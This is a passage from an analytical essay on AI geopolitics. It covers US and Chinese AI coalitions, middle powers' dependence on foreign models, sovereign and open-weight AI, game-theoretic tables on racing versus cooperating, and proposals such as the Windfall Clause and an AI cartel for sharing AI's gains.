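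By August, Blablová was describing the export licensing of Anthropic's models as brief, but cited it as an example of confusing and rapidly changing American policy. She suggested that China might look like the more predictable partner.

The EU signed the Pax Silica declaration, which promises to "endeavor" to provide access, in the same month that European users lost access to two of the best models. At the June event, Helberg defended careful releases as a way to ensure that partners did not "get attacked or compromised in unintended ways". This worry is reasonable for models that can find security flaws, but careful releases also mean that American officials decide when a partner is ready.

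### Growing richer on the periphery

Leicht fears that middle powers will end up on a permanent periphery, which is a concern about relative gains. Many American insiders, Leicht writes, talk as if their economy will grow at least 5% a year. If the leader grew 5% a year for 20 years and a middle power grew 2%, the middle power's output would rise by almost half. But if its economy started at half the size of the leader's, it would end at 28% of the leader's size. The country would have more medicine, leisure and comfort than it has now, but much less say in world affairs.

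Most protections for American workers are domestic. American voters can demand taxes on AI companies, and the US government can spend the proceeds on people who lose their jobs. Displaced workers in Italy or Japan cannot vote in American elections, and their governments cannot tax the profits of companies in San Francisco as easily as the US government can.

A natural response is to protect the home market and build a national AI champion. Leicht expects this to make matters worse. The government would keep out the best foreign AI so that its own developers have customers. Local firms would then pay more for worse tools, and their products would become too expensive to sell abroad, much as high energy prices have hurt exporters in many countries. Those firms would ask for protection too, and the government would extend it to more of the economy. By the time the subsidies ran out, opening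 the market would be so painful that no government would want to do it.

Supporters of protection can point to Taiwan and South Korea, which shielded young industries that later competed worldwide. Leicht replies that both were then growing faster than the rest of the world, so they gained on their competitors with each year of protection. A middle power with an aging population would fall further behind the AI leaders under protection, because it would grow more slowly. It would also have little to sell them, since they would already have better AI.

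Leicht would rather see middle powers trade for access. American developers are short of sites and electricity. Other countries can offer both, along with money and political tolerance for data centers, in exchange for guaranteed access to the models that run there. Leicht thinks Washington would find it hard to break such a deal because the United States would lose computing power that American companies had already paid for.

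This guarantee looks weaker after the June order. Washington could bar local users from a model while the data center kept serving Americans, and the host country would then have to threaten to cut off the electricity. That threat might work for the UAE, which will host a very large site, but it would not work for a country with one modest data center.

Leicht makes the strong assumptions that AI keeps advancing quickly, that American companies capture most of the gains, and that power goes to whoever uses the best AI. If Furman is right that cheaper models are good enough for most work, countries on the periphery would be much less disadvantaged. Both make an exception for fields such as cyber defense, and Leicht adds financial trading.

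### The case for sovereign AI

Sovereign AI means that a country controls the models, data and computers its economy and government rely on. A government can train its own frontier model, which Leicht rightly considers out of reach for almost every country, or train a smaller one for local needs. Taiwan is building a language model from Taiwanese government data and minority languages to depend less on Chinese models, as Johanna Costigan describes in *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, published by Stanford University's DigiChina forum.

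The cheapest route is to use open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download, adapt and run. A foreign government cannot switch off a model that already runs on a country's own computers. In the CEIAS collection, the economist Alicia García Herrero writes that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, approaches frontier quality at a fraction of Western list prices. The WTO's finding that countries gain far more from using AI than from producing it also favors this route, because a country can use open models widely without having an AI developer of its own.

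Leicht's argument about protection applies only partly to such a policy, because a firm that adapts a good open model isn't paying more for a worse tool, as long as its government also lets it buy a better one.

Open models also create dependence. The strongest ones are Chinese, and Kendra Schaefer, in the DigiChina forum, calls their popularity a chance for China to build global reliance on its technology. Access to new models may also end. García Herrero notes that companies make very little profit from models they give away, and Leicht thinks Chinese firms are already moving away from open release. Rebecca Arcesati, also in the forum, cites media reports that Beijing may restrict foreign access. If new models became unavailable, existing downloads would keep working but fall further behind each month. Blablová says studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to trick into unsafe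 behavior than comparable Western ones.

Relying on one superpower has a different weakness, because a country stakes its security on both that power's success and its goodwill. Partners of the United States would be tied to the losing side if it lost its lead, and no better off if it kept its lead but lost interest in sharing. A government that is 90% sure of American success and 90% sure of American goodwill can be only about 81% sure of both, if the two are independent.

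Suppose, as an invented example, that a country's output is 20% higher with American models if access lasts, but 5% lower if Washington cuts it off after its firms have come to depend on them. Open models would raise output by 12% whatever Washington does. Using American models while keeping open ones ready as a fallback costs 2% of output, so the country gains 18% if access lasts and 10% if it doesn't.

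| Chance that access lasts | American models only | Open models only | American models with an open fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 12% | 11.6% |
| 50% | 7.5% | 12% | 14% |
| 81% | 15.3% | 12% | 16.5% |
| 95% | 18.8% | 12% | 17.6% |

The fallback gives the best expected result when the chance is between 25% and 88%. Committing everything to one option makes sense only if a government trusts Washington almost completely or hardly at all. The case for a fallback is weaker for defense, where an older model may not protect against an attacker with a newer one. There a middle power probably needs an ally with frontier AI, and Leicht accepts that this means deep dependence and some submission.

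### Doubts among the members

Enthusiasm for Pax Silica varies among its members. The Dutch government attended the first summit but had not signed by April, despite repeated American requests, and was listed as a member only in June. *Pax Silica*, from Spain's Elcano Royal Institute, argues that Europe has a weak bargaining position because it has no common policy for its chip industry. Several European governments steer their purchases toward domestic AI, which is in tension with a coalition that helps its members buy American products. Israel describes its membership as "Collaborative Sovereignty", according to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*. Israeli officials present alliances as the way to reduce dependence on outside suppliers.

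The Philippines also has reasons to hesitate. It is one of the largest producers of nickel ore but sends most of it abroad for refining. The Atlantic Council warns that Pax Silica will not solve its mineral problem by signing memorandums with producing countries while others do the processing, and proposes a fund to build refineries where the mines are. Without such a fund, Filipinos could see the coalition as a new buyer for their raw ore. They also have more to fear than most from the AI their minerals would help build, because call centers bring in much of the country's foreign income. The Philippines was a participant by June but did not sign the San Francisco Declaration.

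WAICO's members may also have doubts about China. Costigan writes that China's claim to belong to the developing world becomes harder to believe as its economic power grows. China calls for respect for every culture's approach to AI, but Costigan doubts it would extend that respect to Taiwan's language model.

### Whether the blocs reduce rivalry

Some disputes within Pax Silica have eased. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework offended India, Singapore and the UAE by placing them in a second tier, but all three are now signatories. Israel and Qatar, which have no diplomatic relations, signed the San Francisco Declaration together. If each member performs a step the others need, all of them have a reason to stay on good terms, as in a symbiotic order.

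The groupings have a less welcome effect on relations between the United States and China. Washington officially describes Pax Silica as "a positive-sum partnership" that is not about isolating others, according to IBTimes UK's *US‑Led Pax Silica Push Might Isolate China*. Helberg used harsher terms in testimony to Congress reported by New India Abroad, arguing that the defining question was who would control AI's industrial base and "who will be forced to depend on those who do". In the Shanghai speech, Xi opposed "overstretching the national security concept", a familiar Chinese complaint about American policy.

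China has kept WAICO formally open. In October it invited the European Commission to join, according to Зеркало.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*, and in November its ambassador in Washington publicly urged the United States to join (UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*). Beijing gave up nothing by making these invitations, and acceptance would have brought prestige to an organization headquartered in Shanghai.

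Snidal's argument that relative gains matter less among many states assumes that the states compete separately. If most governments joined one of two blocs, there would be two competitors again, and each would have more reason to worry about the other's gains. The world is still far from that. Even if every EU country is counted as a member of Pax Silica, more than 100 of the 193 members of the United Nations belong to neither grouping. Most members of either grouping can still trade with the other side, and both groupings are too loose to stop them.

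Pax Silica could make conflict between the United States and China more likely if it succeeds. The American government agreed to a truce in 2025 largely because China could withhold rare earths. If the coalition built enough mines and refineries to replace Chinese supply, the United States would be safer from blackmail but would also lose that reason for restraint. China would likewise have less to lose from a break if it could make its own advanced chips. New refineries take years to build, so for now China keeps most of its leverage.

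## Proposals for sharing the gains from AI

Members of Pax Silica and WAICO receive AI on terms that Washington or Beijing can change alone. Several writers have proposed firmer ways to share the gains with poorer countries or between rivals. The most hopeful argument is that even rivals will prefer a secure share to a race for dominance if the gains are large enough.

### When a secure half beats a gamble on everything

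In the 2024 essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the engineer Eric Drexler argues that a large enough increase in resources would give states less reason to fight over them. A "Paretotopian" future, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is one in which almost everyone is better off than today and almost nobody is worse off. When two states divide a fixed stock of resources, one can gain only what the other loses. Drexler argues that if the stock grew a thousandfold, getting 90% of it rather than 50% would be a minor improvement from today's position, while a state that fought for the larger share could lose everything.

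Suppose two states have 1 unit each. If they cooperate, each ends up with 50, and if they race, the winner gets 100 and the loser keeps 0.5. A state that values resources logarithmically values every doubling equally. Compared with cooperating, winning the race gains it one doubling, from 50 to 100, while losing takes away more than six and a half, from 50 to 0.5. It therefore races only if its odds of winning are better than about 6.6 to 1, which is a chance of about 87%.

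The choice is different for a state that cares only about its share of the total. Cooperating gives it 50%, and racing gives it either 99.5% or 0.5%. It therefore races if it has a better than even chance of winning, however large the gains are.

| Each state's resources if they cooperate | Winner's and loser's resources if they race | Chance above which a logarithmic state races | Chance above which a share-minded state races |
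|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no growth) | 2 and 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 4 and 0.5 | 67% | 50% |
| 5 | 10 and 0.5 | 77% | 50% |
| 50 | 100 and 0.5 | 87% | 50% |
| 500 | 1,000 and 0.5 | 91% | 50% |

Grieco's formula gives almost the same answer as the last column. It counts every unit of gain equally, so with gains of 50 the threshold stays close to one half for any k, including zero. The first state is cautious because of diminishing returns, which the formula leaves out. Sensitivity to gaps still matters once returns diminish. A state that puts equal weight on the logarithm of its own resources and the logarithm of the ratio of its resources to its rival's would race at any chance of winning above about 62%.

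Drexler adds that trying to take everything risks conflict. If the race carried a 10% chance of a war that left both states with 0.1, the logarithmic state would cooperate even if it had a 99% chance of winning a race that stayed peaceful. The risk of war would not make the share-minded state any more cautious, because a war that ruins both equally leaves its share at one half.

A state that is far ahead may refuse an equal split but accept one that favors it. The next table shows the least each side would accept instead of racing, out of the 100 units they could have together.

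| Leader's chance of winning | Leader's minimum, logarithmic | Rival's minimum, logarithmic | Leader's minimum, share-minded | Rival's minimum, share-minded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 | 7 | 50 | 50 |
| 70% | 20 | 2.5 | 70 | 30 |
| 90% | 59 | 0.8 | 90 | 10 |
| 99% | 95 | 0.5 | 99 | 1 |

Two states with logarithmic utility have room to bargain even when the leader is nearly certain to win, but two states that care about their share of the total have none, because the smallest shares they would accept always add up to 100 percent.

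### What the argument needs

Drexler points out that the decision has to be made in a single step. If growth came as a series of doublings, and each one offered a gamble between quadrupling one's current resources and halving them, the threshold would be only 67% each time. A government that expects fast but gradual growth therefore has more reason to grab resources than one that foresees the whole expansion.

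Diminishing returns also apply better to consumption than to military power, since a tenth army division may decide a battle while a tenth car adds little to a family's comfort. Drexler grants that a desire for power over others remains a problem. The argument therefore also depends on the claim that one state's wealth need not threaten another's security. In a later essay, *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, Drexler proposes that rivals use AI to design and build defensive systems on a huge scale while checking that neither builds many offensive ones. Defense could then hold even if each defensive system cost more than the weapon it stops, because there would be far more defensive systems than weapons.

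The transition looks dangerous because a state that finished its defenses first could attack without much fear of retaliation. Rivals would therefore have to build at matching speeds and let each other monitor the work. Drexler expects inspection methods that reveal only one agreed fact, but governments have yet to trust such methods for inspecting their main weapons.

Drexler recommends that governments draw up plans for cooperation while continuing their current policies, then switch late, once the risks have become obvious. The proposal assumes that neither side can predict the outcome of the race. If so, few governments should think their chance of winning is above 87%. But governments can be overconfident, and the uncertainty might also clear up, leaving the leader with the least reason to share. The rival would also have to believe that the leader will hand over the rival's share when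 it could keep everything, which is the commitment problem again.

Some American analysts think the leader has nothing to gain from a deal. The defense think tank NIPP (2026) argues that China knows it is behind in frontier models and in the hardware to run them, so it would benefit from slowing everyone else down while it tried to speed up. This is a good objection to a pause, which takes away the leader's advantage and offers nothing in return, but a weaker one to a bargain that gives the leader more than half of the gains.

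### A promise made before the profits arrive

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause in 2020. As *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) describes it, an AI company promises to donate part of its profits once they pass a very high threshold, such as a noticeable fraction of the world's output. A trust, an international body or a charity that makes cash transfers would distribute the money. The company signs before it has such profits, when the promise costs little and earns goodwill.

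If a company pledged 20% of any profit above 1% of world output, it would owe nothing until its annual profit passed about $1.2 trillion, several times the largest any company has reported. At a profit of $2.2 trillion, it would owe $200 billion, roughly what all rich countries together gave in foreign aid in 2024. That would be about $285 a year for each of the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty.

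Auditors could verify a company's profits, and a court could enforce its promise to share them if the promise were legally binding. OpenAI's voluntary version did not last. The company capped investors' returns and planned to send everything above the cap to a nonprofit. Dennis and colleagues reported that it wanted to drop the cap to attract investors. It did so in October 2025 and gave the nonprofit about a quarter of its shares instead.

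The clause would also pay nothing if competition kept AI cheap. Most of the gains would then go to the firms and countries that use AI, as Furman expects, and no single company would reach the threshold. The clause would do little to calm a rival government either, since donations to poor households don't change which country has the strongest AI.

### Sharing technology, access or money

Governments could share gains too, and philosophers have argued that they should. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) contrasts two inventions. The Chamberlens, a London family of barber-surgeons, kept the obstetric forceps secret for more than three generations while women died in childbirth. Volvo let every carmaker use its three-point seat belt without paying. The paper gives five moral arguments that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology.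 One rests on human rights, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that it loses its force once people's basic needs are met. This argument therefore supports transfers to Ethiopia much more strongly than transfers to Italy, even if Italy falls far behind.

Some gains will spread through markets anyway. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, separate that passive spread from deliberate sharing. Dennis and colleagues sort deliberate schemes by what the leader hands over:

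- **Resources for developing AI**, such as computing power, data and training for engineers. These help a country build its own industry, but they also help it compete.
- **Access to finished systems**, through cheaper subscriptions or open models. In early 2025, moderate use of a leading model cost about $18 a month, equal to 9% of monthly output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Prices have fallen since.
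- **Money**, through foreign aid, a global fund, or a public body that buys shares in AI companies and pays out the dividends. The share-buying version works partly as insurance, because the dividends rise when AI companies prosper, which is probably when other people's jobs are most at risk.

In all three proposals, a leading state or its companies would pay, and countries without frontier AI would benefit. The leading state may have self-interested reasons to share. It can make access conditional on safety rules, much as the American "Atoms for Peace" program offered civilian nuclear technology to countries that accepted limits on its use. It can also win customers for its companies and support for its export controls.

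The leader can easily check whether a recipient follows the terms, especially if the model runs on the leader's computers, and it can cut off a country that breaks them. The recipient has no similar way to make the leader keep its promises. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that plans around promised benefits and then loses them may end up more vulnerable than before. The American order that cut off foreign users in June 2026 showed how quickly a country can lose those benefits.

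The record of foreign aid is also discouraging. The United Nations asks rich countries to give 0.7% of national income, and in 2023 only five of 31 donors gave more than that. If the United States alone met the target, it would give over $200 billion a year, as much as the windfall payment in the example above.

Sharing technology can also intensify a race. If entering costs a lagging state 10, the prize is 100, and its chance of winning is 5%, its expected winnings are only 5, so it stays out. If the leader shares technology that raises that chance to 20%, the expected winnings rise to 20 and the lagging state enters. Sharing money avoids most of this problem if the recipient does not spend it on computing power for the race.

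### Building AI together

Under other proposals, states would develop frontier AI jointly. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews several of them, including a Multinational AGI Consortium, in which countries would pool money and researchers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) discusses a narrower partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies. Members would fund the project and receive its benefits, and they could divide contracts according to contribution, as the European Space Agency does.

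Members would need to know that nobody was training a powerful model in secret. Training takes so many advanced chips that governments could track the chips instead of inspecting the software. Some proposals also penalize outsiders by requiring states that meet the safety standard to restrict trade in AI products with states that don't. A leading state might join because its allies have electricity, sites, money and machines that it lacks. But it would have to give up sole control, and an administration that expects to win alone is unlikely to do that.

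A partnership of allies would leave China facing a richer and better-organized competitor. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller suggests the partnership might still reassure Beijing because allies could restrain American policy. Mueller also advises making rewards continuous and conditional on good behavior, so that each side loses something whenever it breaks the deal. After one large payment, the recipient would have nothing further to lose.

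Joint projects could also pay for things that every member wants. Suppose ten countries each get 20 cents of benefit from every dollar that any of them spends on preventing pandemics. None would spend a dollar alone, but if all ten do, each pays one dollar and gets two dollars of benefit. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* uses a similar argument to recommend spreading power widely, because such deals become more valuable as more parties join. It also warns against highly fragmented governance, in which nobody can organize the deal.

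### A cartel of the leaders

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubt that any treaty could limit AI itself. An inspector in a nuclear power plant learns little about a country's armed forces, but an inspector checking AI systems would need to see algorithms, data and how the army uses them, which no government would allow. Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose a smaller agreement, in which the leading states and companies would keep military AI recognizably different from civilian AI.

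Rockets are a precedent. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in much the same way. Both militaries later moved their missiles into hardened underground silos, while the space agencies kept large liquid-fueled rockets above ground, so outsiders could tell missiles from launchers.

Members of the "AI cartel" would put verifiable watermarks in military AI, run it on separate hardware or isolated networks, and make its decisions explainable. They would audit one another's military systems. Countries outside the cartel could buy military AI or receive security guarantees only if they followed the same rules. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of nuclear exporters, works this way and kept sensitive technology from India until 2008.

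The arrangement involves no payments. Armed forces and their suppliers bear the cost of the rules, and outsiders accept conditions they did not write. The leaders agree because visible weapons deter better than hidden ones and because they can later limit weapons they can see. Companies join to keep government customers. American chemical firms supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion could have cost them $600 million a year.

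The cartel would share little of AI's wealth, but it could make each side less sensitive to gaps by showing how much of the other's gain was going into weapons. Its weak point is that a state could cheat by leaving off the watermark that identifies a system as military, so the lack of a mark would not prove that a system is civilian.

Vaynman and Volpe accept that cheating would wreck the scheme if a secret lead could last long or bring a large military advantage. They assume that neither would happen and that companies would keep making their breakthroughs public. Both assumptions fail on the fastest route in Sytsma's model, where AI speeds up its own development. Openness has already declined, as shown by the 2026 limits on access to Anthropic's strongest models.

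### Goods that growth cannot multiply

Even perfect sharing of AI's output would leave some things to fight over. In "The Mirage of Abundance", a paper summarized on PhilPeople, the philosopher Jens Jørund Tyssedal argues that AI cannot end scarcity, so conflicts of interest and reasons to misuse AI will persist. Tyssedal builds on the economist Fred Hirsch's idea of positional goods, whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed. Tyssedal's University of Bergen profile lists untouched nature, urban housing, attractive jobs and high status as examples. For states, the equivalents would be territory such as Taiwan, control of a strait, and being the leading power.

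Drexler's reasoning strengthens this objection. A state that values resources logarithmically and would give up 10% of its output for a disputed island will still give up 10% when it is 50 times richer. Drexler thinks most people lose interest in extra wealth faster than that, and gives the example of someone who would care more about doubling an income of $100,000 than about doubling one of $100 million. If governments are similar, they would give up a growing fraction of their output for the island as they got richer. Abundance would then give them more reason to fight over the island, even though they would have less reason to fight over wealth.

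Richer states also have more to lose in a war, which partly offsets the effect. Competition over scarce things doesn't always lead to violence. Seven countries claim parts of Antarctica, and the 1959 Antarctic Treaty set those claims aside without settling them. It helped that nobody had much use for the land, which is not true of Taiwan.

Abundance may also create new kinds of scarcity. In MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas describes how Starbucks cut staff and automated more of its work, then hired more baristas because customers valued being served by people. A country could sell that kind of service to visitors, but governments seem unlikely to fight over it.

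### If states stop needing one another

The symbiotic order depends on countries needing each other, and AI might remove that need. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which robots take over mining, farming, manufacturing and weapons production, and cheap solar power replaces imported fuel. Each country begins to see the others as expendable and expects them to see it the same way. Diplomats have less trade to bargain with, governments prepare for war, and each country's preparations alarm the others.

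The story's economics is sound, because two countries gain nothing from trade once their relative costs are equal, as in Samuelson's example. If every country could run the same machines on equally cheap power, most of the difference in skills would disappear.

Some differences between countries would remain, because ore deposits can't be moved and a good chip factory is so expensive that the world needs only a few. *What will be scarce?* explores the possibility that people will keep preferring some work done by people, in which case human labor would keep its value even where machines could copy the product. A government that wanted to preserve mutual need for the sake of peace could choose not to duplicate a partner's specialty, but the partner could exploit that dependence.

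Self-sufficiency also weakens one cause of war, since a country that can feed and supply itself has less reason to fear the exclusion that Copeland described. The dangerous stage may be the transition, when one country no longer needs its rival but the rival still needs it.

### When taking pays better than trading

Most of what a modern economy produces comes from its people, and conquerors find it hard to make people work well. If machines did nearly all the work, income would come from land, ore, power plants and data centers, which an army can seize. The numbers below are invented and describe a country with an annual output of 100. They assume the conqueror gets half of the income from property because the fighting destroys the rest.

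| Each year | Today | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Income from work | 60 | 5 |
| Income from property | 40 | 95 |
| Conqueror's take | 20 | 47.5 |
| Cost of occupation | 25 | 15 |
| Net gain from conquest | −5 | 32.5 |
| Gain from peaceful trade instead | 5 | 5 |

Conquest goes from yielding 10 a year less than trade to yielding 27.5 a year more. Occupation costs less in the second column because the conqueror no longer needs the population to cooperate, which also makes the prospect frightening for the people who live there.

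The best reply is that war puts the conqueror's own output at risk. If that output is 500, a risk of about 5.5% of losing all of it cancels the gain. Against a country with nuclear weapons, or one with a reliable ally that has them, the risk could easily be that high. Fearon's argument that AI will not make nuclear powers safe to invade therefore rebuts the objection for these countries. It does not apply to a mineral-rich country without such weapons or allies, which would have to make its property worthless to an invader, for instance by preparing to wreck its own power plants and erase its own models.

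Shared ownership might also discourage attacks. If a fund like the one Dennis and colleagues describe gave many countries shares in the leading AI companies, a country that attacked those companies' data centers would lose its own dividends. But a government can also take foreigners' shares without using military force. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russian central-bank reserves, and a country that lived on dividends from its rival's AI companies would face the same risk.
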